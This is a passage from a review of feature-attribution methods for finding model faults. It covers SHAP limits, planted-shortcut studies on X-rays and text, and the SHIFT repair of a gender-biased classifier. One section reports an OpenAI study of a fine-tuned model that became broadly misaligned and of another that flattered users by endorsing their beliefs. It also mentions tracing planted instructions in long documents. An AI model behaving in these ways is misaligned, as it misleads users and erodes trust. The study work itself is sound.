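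Günther and colleagues prove that if the class of models is unrestricted, then where one gradient or SHAP explanation is uninformative, any finite number of them is too. Dropping the completeness requirement does not by itself make scores informative. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that completeness is too restrictive and builds scores from simple step-like functions using linearity alone. Such scores would fall outside the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, but so do gradients, which are still uninformative on rich classes of models.

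How reassuring the positive results are depends on the model. They readily cover shallow trees and smooth curves with a known bound on how fast their slopes change. Boosted ensembles are harder, because a thousand trees of depth 10 can together act like a single tree of depth 10,000, and a limit that loose provides very little information. Developers of large neural networks rarely have a useful bound on how fast the slopes change. Günther and colleagues also stress that a good explanation must be informative, but that being informative is far from sufficient.

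They still consider attribution a reasonable heuristic for exploring data and debugging code, where a misleading score wastes some time. They see a problem in high-risk uses, where people expect to rely on the scores. This view fits the theorems, which rule out drawing safe conclusions from scores alone. A developer can still use scores to choose which features to change first, then run the model to see what those changes do.

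### When a low score does justify dropping a feature

Scientists often average the absolute SHAP values over their data and discard the features with the lowest averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a model can still depend on a feature even when its SHAP value is zero for every row.

A small example shows how. Half the patients in a dataset attend clinic A, which gives everyone a blood test that comes back low or high equally often. The other half attend clinic B, which doesn't offer the test. The model returns these outputs:

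| Test result | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −1 | 3 (never occurs) |
| High | 1 | −3 (never occurs) |
| Not tested | 0 (never occurs) | 0 |

At clinic A the output depends entirely on the test, but the marginal SHAP score for the test is zero for a patient there with a low result. The average output over the data is 0. If the test result is added first, the clinic is still drawn at random, so the output rises to 1, the average of −1 and 3. If the clinic is added first, the output stays at 0, and adding the test result then lowers it to −1. The two changes, 1 and −1, average to zero because the calculation includes the model's outputs for patients who don't exist, which cancel out its behaviour on real patients. The score is also zero for patients with a high result and for everyone at clinic B.

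Bhattacharjee and colleagues remedy this by shuffling each column of the data independently before computing the scores. The shuffled data include patients with test results at clinic B, whose scores for the test are 2 and −2. The test's average absolute score over the shuffled data is 0.5, so the test no longer looks irrelevant.

They prove that after this step, a small average score does mean that the feature can be removed with little effect on the model's predictions. The guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP, even if its estimates aren't close to the true Shapley values. The guarantee doesn't contradict the negative result about finite numbers of explanations, because that result allows for models that misbehave in regions too small for a sample to hit, and such regions hardly affect an average.

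The guarantee covers the model's behaviour on the shuffled rows, many of which may describe patients who could never exist, so an analyst may keep a feature that matters only for those patients. The guarantee justifies dropping a feature with a low average score, but a high average doesn't show whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output for any particular patient.

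## Do these tools help people find and fix faults?

Attribution is known as a debugging tool largely because of a few memorable demonstrations. In the best known, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME and deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

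Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw ten predictions from a classifier that told wolves from huskies. Eight were right, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's maps for the same photographs, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

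The maps seem to have helped the students settle on an explanation that nearly half had already considered. But no group looked at the photographs a second time without maps, so some of the change may have come from being asked twice. The students also judged only a faulty classifier, so the result doesn't show how often LIME's maps would make people distrust a good one.

Two experiments with crowd workers came closer to real debugging. In one, Ribeiro and colleagues took the classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and made a second version by removing many of the words that wouldn't generalise. The original was more accurate on held-out messages (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on websites about the same subjects (57.3% against 69.0%), so choosing by held-out accuracy would have been a mistake. Workers who saw the words ranked most important for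 a handful of messages were good at picking the version that generalised better.

In the other experiment, workers marked words that they thought the original classifier shouldn't use, and the researchers retrained it without those words. After three rounds of about 3.6 minutes each, the workers had removed an average of 200 words, and the new classifiers did much better on the websites. The workers didn't need to know machine learning to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism.

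In all these cases the researchers knew the fault beforehand. The source tag that Lapuschkin and colleagues found on horse photographs is better evidence, since nobody had planted it. But successes don't show how many faults people missed while looking at similar maps, and to measure that, researchers have to plant faults and count the ones people miss.

### Shortcuts planted in X-rays and dog photographs

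Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this for three tasks in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022): estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and naming a dog's breed. They added a shortcut (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class only.

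To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to images that the network did not already assign to that class and counted how often the prediction switched. They called a network faulty if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and class.

They then computed heatmaps with four gradient-based methods and compared them using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They made three comparisons:

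- For a known shortcut, they compared the faulty network's map of an image containing the shortcut with an ideal map that highlights only the shortcut. A high value is good.
- For an unknown shortcut, they compared the faulty and normal networks' maps of an image without it. A high value is bad, because nothing in the map would alert an engineer.
- For false alarms, they compared the two networks' maps of an image that contains the shortcut. A high value is bad, because the normal network's map then resembles the faulty one's.

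The table gives the results for hand X-rays.

| Method | Tag: known | Tag: unknown | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known | Blur: unknown | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

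The maps highlighted the tag when the image contained it and the network relied on it. They mostly missed the blur, even though the researchers knew exactly where to look. On the other two tasks, no method scored above 0.35 for a known blur.

The false alarms are more troubling because they undermine the successes. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the normal network's maps with the ideal tag-only map. On dog photographs, the plain gradient scored 0.76 against that ideal for the normal network and 0.71 for the faulty one. So a bright tag on the heatmap was no evidence that the network relied on the tag. Sharp edges and high contrast may be enough to make a tag stand out.

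The values for unknown shortcuts are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not warn an engineer of the shortcut, but by their own rule of thumb, values of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the two networks' maps were only weakly similar. However, two sound networks might differ as much. A simpler reason to accept the conclusion is that a heatmap of an image without a tag can't highlight the tag, and an engineer with only one network has no normal one to compare it with.

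### Two hundred people judge a model

A map could still help people in ways that a similarity index doesn't measure, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people. About half had trained a machine-learning model, and 52 were unfamiliar with the field. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one of two randomly chosen groups that the model might rely on a shortcut.

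Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, concept activation scores, training-point rankings, or only the predictions. Concept activation scores measure how sensitive a class is to a concept, such as "has a hospital tag", that the user defines with example images. Training-point rankings list the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Not told: normal model | Not told: faulty model | Told: normal model | Told: faulty model |
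|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No explanation led participants who weren't told about the shortcut to reliably reject the faulty model. SmoothGrad lowered their median rating from 4 to 3, a drop the paper reports as statistically significant, so the maps made people more hesitant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hesitant reviewer may still approve the model. Telling people about the shortcut didn't lower the SmoothGrad rating any further. The median fell below 3 only for participants who had both the warning and concept activation, which tests for a named shortcut.

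An earlier paper from the same group, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), asked 54 people to assess dog-breed classifiers in five conditions, using the predictions and attribution maps. Adebayo and colleagues recount that the maps could reveal a shortcut, but people struggled to use them to diagnose faults. The 2022 paper traces much of this conflict to whether the user already suspects the right fault.

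### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps can contain plenty of evidence about an unknown shortcut, even if people don't notice it. They replaced the human reviewer with a second network that predicts from a heatmap whether the original model relies on a shortcut. The second network's accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and random guessing scores 0.5.

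For each of three shortcuts (a small square, a stripe and faint noise), Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models to classify simple computer-generated shapes. They trained the second network to tell faulty models from normal ones using the heatmaps of 140 of these models, then tested it on the other 60. With integrated gradients, it was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of images and 99% to 100% on the other. On the second set, it was almost as accurate for images from other classes that did not contain the shortcut. The researchers saw nothing in those heatmaps that a person could use.

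They also criticised the 2022 measures. In a toy test, they compared ideal heatmaps, which showed exactly what each model used, with heatmaps of pure noise. The known-shortcut measure gave 1.000 for the ideal maps and 0.965 for noise. The unknown-shortcut measure, where lower is better, gave 0.991 and 0.996. Measures that barely separate a perfect explanation from noise are a poor basis for fine comparisons, but the gap between the tag and the blur in the X-ray results is too large to dismiss for that reason.

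The reply shows that a shortcut leaves traces throughout a model's heatmaps, but it doesn't give an engineer a way to find one. To train the second network, Cardozo and colleagues needed 140 models labeled by whether they used the shortcut, and anyone who could build that collection would already know what the shortcut was.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) suggests another reason people get little from a good map: it shows which part of the image the model used, but not what it detected there. If a classifier tells two bird species apart by the shape of the beak, the map highlights the beak on both. The work estimated how similar the highlighted regions of different classes look to people. Where they looked alike, the maps did not help users understand the model, however faithful they were. The maps' complexity explained little of the failure.

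One response is to show what the model learned from. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, link a prediction to specific regions of training images. They report that this exposed shortcuts that conventional attribution missed, in which the model relied on small patches. A reviewer who sees the same patch highlighted in many training images is much more likely to recognise it as a fault.

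### Does a more faithful map help?

Developers of attribution methods usually try to improve faithfulness, assuming that this will help people understand the model better. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with another 200 people. They simulated an AI system that sorted line charts into two classes by a pattern in one part of the line. Because they had written the rule, they could draw highlights that overlapped that part by exactly 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.

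Each participant saw highlights of one quality. They predicted the system's answer for 20 charts with feedback, then for 20 without. The charts had no real-world meaning, so participants couldn't rely on common sense as they can with photographs of animals.

People predicted less accurately when the highlights were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct. The drop from 70% to 55% made no further difference, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Less correct highlights reduced the number of people who worked out the rule, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants predicted well above chance.

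Some of the people who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the system had used. People's own ratings tracked accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct, so asking reviewers whether a heatmap helped them is no substitute for testing whether they can say what the model will do. Baer and colleagues tested highlights that looked like attributions but did not come from a real method. This makes the result cleaner, but it is unclear how it applies to messier maps.

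### Which method finds a planted shortcut?

A reviewer who suspects the right fault can still miss it by choosing the wrong attribution method. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) added a shortcut (a tag, bright vertical lines or a dark slanted edge) to chest X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts. They measured what share of the shortcut's pixels ranked among the top 10% in the attribution map, using only images where adding the shortcut reversed the prediction.

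SHAP did best of the five methods tested on an ordinary network. It was very good at finding the tag but poor at finding the lines, probably because it scored whole patches of pixels and a small tag fits inside a patch. Guided backpropagation gave the shortcut a similar share whether or not the network relied on it. This fits the 2022 results, in which it had the highest scores for known tags but also the most false alarms.

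For text, in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues planted invented words in film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, one word determined the label. In another, the word counted only if a second word was also present, and in a third, the order of two words determined the label. The models classified at least 99.7% of the planted examples correctly, compared with 50% for models trained on the original data, so the researchers knew which words mattered.

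The table shows the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top in one-sentence film reviews. The LSTM is an older kind of network than BERT and processes text in sequence.

| Method | BERT: one word | BERT: word in context | BERT: word order | LSTM: one word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: word order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
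| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered inputs | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM on the two harder shortcuts. Small changes in settings also affected the scores. Averaging the gradient values in each word's embedding, which let positive and negative values cancel, lowered the gradient method's score on BERT from 0.99 to about 0.4 for the single-word shortcut. Using a zero baseline instead of a mask token lowered the score for integrated gradients from 0.71 to 0.29.

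An engineer therefore can't rely on any published ranking to choose a method for a new model. Bastings and colleagues recommend planting a shortcut of the suspected type in a copy of the training data, training the same kind of model on it, and seeing which method finds the shortcut. This requires an extra training run, which is practical for a classifier but not for a large language model.

### OpenAI's search for latents behind bad answers

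Misbehaviour in a language model often can't be traced to a suspicious word in the prompt. In the December 2025 study whose first-order formula appeared earlier, Dupre la Tour and Mossing looked for its source among the latents of two models. The first had been trained further on inaccurate health information and had become misaligned on unrelated subjects too, which is called emergent misalignment. The second sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

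They collected prompts that each model sometimes answered well and sometimes badly. This gave 35 pairs of good and bad completions for the first model and 148 for the second. They kept the 100 latents with the largest average difference in attribution score between the bad and good completions.

A high score only predicted a latent's effect, so they tested each latent by steering. They subtracted its direction from the misaligned model's activations to see whether bad answers became rarer, and added it to the activations of a separate, well-behaved model to see whether bad answers became more common. GPT-5 graded the answers. They used the typical effect of steering with random latents as the control.

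OpenAI's earlier method picked the latents whose activations differed most between a misaligned model and an aligned one. In both cases, the top 100 by attribution included more latents that could steer the behaviour in either direction, and their average effect was larger. This makes sense because further training can change many activations unrelated to the bad answers, whereas an attribution score estimates a latent's effect on those answers. Choosing candidates by attribution also requires only one model, so it can be used when no aligned counterpart exists.

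The same latent, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing call "provocative", ranked first in both cases. It promotes words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and is most active on emotionally charged political commentary. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent they tested.

Steering shows that changing a direction can change the behaviour, which a high attribution score alone does not. But it doesn't show that the latent produced the original bad answers, because steering can push a latent well beyond its normal range, and a model may have several ways to produce the same behaviour. Adding the provocative latent made completions aggressive and extreme in general, so it may control a tone that leads to both faults rather than a mechanism specific to either. A more direct test of the original cause would ablate each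 of the 100 latents on the original prompts and measure how much less likely the bad completions become. With only 100 candidates left, it is practical to measure this exactly.

The study found promising places to intervene, but it didn't repair either model. Demonstrating a repair would also require evidence that the model still does everything else well with the latent suppressed.

### Removing gender from a job classifier

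Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, found and fixed a fault in a classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using the internal activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could score perfectly on that data by learning either profession or gender.

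The method, SHIFT, first used attribution to find the 67 latents that contributed most to the classifier's accuracy. The researchers read the passages that activated each latent, along with the words it promoted, and judged that 55 were irrelevant to the classifier's task. One of these promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. They ablated all 55, then optionally trained the classifier a little more on the same biased data.

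The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
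| 55 latents ablated, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 latents chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The repaired classifier performed almost as well as one that had never had the fault, and the repair used no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. Choosing latents by reading them worked as well on average as choosing them with the balanced labels, and better for the worst group. Attribution cut the number of latents to 67, few enough for a person to read one by one.

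Marks and colleagues could not run the same procedure on neurons because they could interpret essentially none of them. Newer tools for interpreting neurons might change that. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) later reported that the repair worked even better with sparse autoencoders specialised for the subject matter.

This case favours SHIFT in several ways. The model was tiny, and gender is easy to recognise in a list of words. SHIFT doesn't require the user to name the shortcut in advance, but the people judging the latents had built the gender bias into the data. The main comparison also lacks a control that ablates 55 random latents from the same 67. A trial with reviewers who don't know what is wrong with the classifier would allow a fairer comparison with the 2022 user study.

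### A working procedure

In the successful cases, attribution narrowed a search and an experiment then settled the question. Ribeiro's crowd workers read a few words per message, OpenAI steered with 100 latents out of about two million, and ContextCite picks out the few sentences in a long document that might contain a planted instruction. Most failures came from asking people to approve or reject a model by looking at attribution maps. The evidence supports a five-step procedure, shown here for a hospital worried about tags on its X-rays.

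1. State a suspicion that could turn out to be false, such as "the network predicts arthritis because of the tag". An engineer with no suspicion can look for one by clustering heatmaps, reading the top latents or asking a radiologist what differs between the hospitals that supplied the images. Finding nothing at this stage is not a clean bill of health.
2. Compute scores for images that contain the tag, and for the class that the tag would favour. Adebayo and colleagues stress both conditions. If a training run is affordable, rehearse with a planted tag to choose the method.
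3. Edit the input and run the network again. Remove the tag from images that have one, paste it onto images that don't, and count how often the prediction changes. For an internal feature, ablate it on the original inputs before trying stronger steering. For a blur, which heatmaps tend to miss, go straight to this step.
4. Repeat the scoring and the edits with a control. Paste a meaningless label of the same size in the same place, or ablate random latents that are equally active. If a network trained without tags is available, check whether its heatmaps highlight the tag too. Should the control have the same effect, the suspicion has not survived.
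5. Repair the fault and test again on data where the tag no longer goes with the diagnosis. The repair may be to crop the images, collect more varied ones or ablate the latents responsible, followed by retraining. Report the worst group as well as the average, and check that accuracy on ordinary patients has not fallen. Then repeat step 3 on the repaired network, because a network that can no longer read the tag may have found another sign of which hospital took the X-ray.
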